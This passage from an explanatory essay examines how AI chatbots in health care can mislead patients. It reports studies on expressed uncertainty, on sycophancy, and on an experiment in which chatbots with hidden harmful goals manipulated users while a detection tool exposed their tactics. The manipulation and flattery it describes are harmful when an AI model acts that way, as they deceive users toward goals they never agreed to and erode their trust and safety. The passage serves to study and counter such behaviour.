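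OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It estimated that a model update had reduced the number of replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%, but it didn't show that users became less dependent.

### Changes to the conversation itself

A chatbot can tell users which of its answers are doubtful, which matters most when they can't judge the answers themselves. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in "I'm Not Sure, But..." (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of AI answers. When the AI answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. The benefit depends on the chatbot hedging only when it has real doubt. If it hedges every answer,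 users can't tell which ones to doubt, and a patient who needs his diuretic may ignore good advice to take it.

The earlier experiments give only mixed support for using a plainer tone on medical questions. Colder models kept their accuracy, but telling a model to put accuracy first made it neglect people's feelings. Flattery also did as much harm in a neutral tone as in a warm one, so a developer who makes a chatbot's tone plainer has to deal with sycophancy separately.

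Handing a patient over to a human is appealing because a nurse can change the time of a dose and take responsibility for the decision. None of the trials described here measured whether handovers improve health. A hospital could find out fairly easily by recording how many patients its AI caller refers, how long they wait and what happens to them.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that exposes manipulation while it is happening. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for everyday advice, for instance about managing money. The chatbot had a hidden and harmful goal, such as pushing them towards risky choices. Half of them used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked each manipulative reply, and people could click to see the tactic and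 the hidden goal it might serve.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal without the tool, compared with 3.3 points with it. People who saw the warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, though their willingness to act on its advice fell less. Most didn't confront the chatbot. They carried on without resisting in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%.

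This is a much bigger effect than AI labels have had, probably because the warnings described what the chatbot was doing as well as identifying it as an AI. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so nobody knows whether the tool would also put people off an honest one. It is also unknown whether the opening notice would have worked as well without the labels.

The tool also read the tactic the chatbot planned before each reply, which it couldn't do in ordinary use. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance, so patients can't yet install a reliable detector on their phones.

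Part of the tool doesn't need a detector, however. The hospital already knows the goal it gave its caller, so it could have the caller begin by saying, "I'm an AI calling for the hospital, which wants you to keep taking your tablets." Article 50 requires only the first half of that sentence. The hospital could give half its patients the full version and the rest the shorter one, then compare how many in each group stop their tablets, ask about an earlier dose, or fall.
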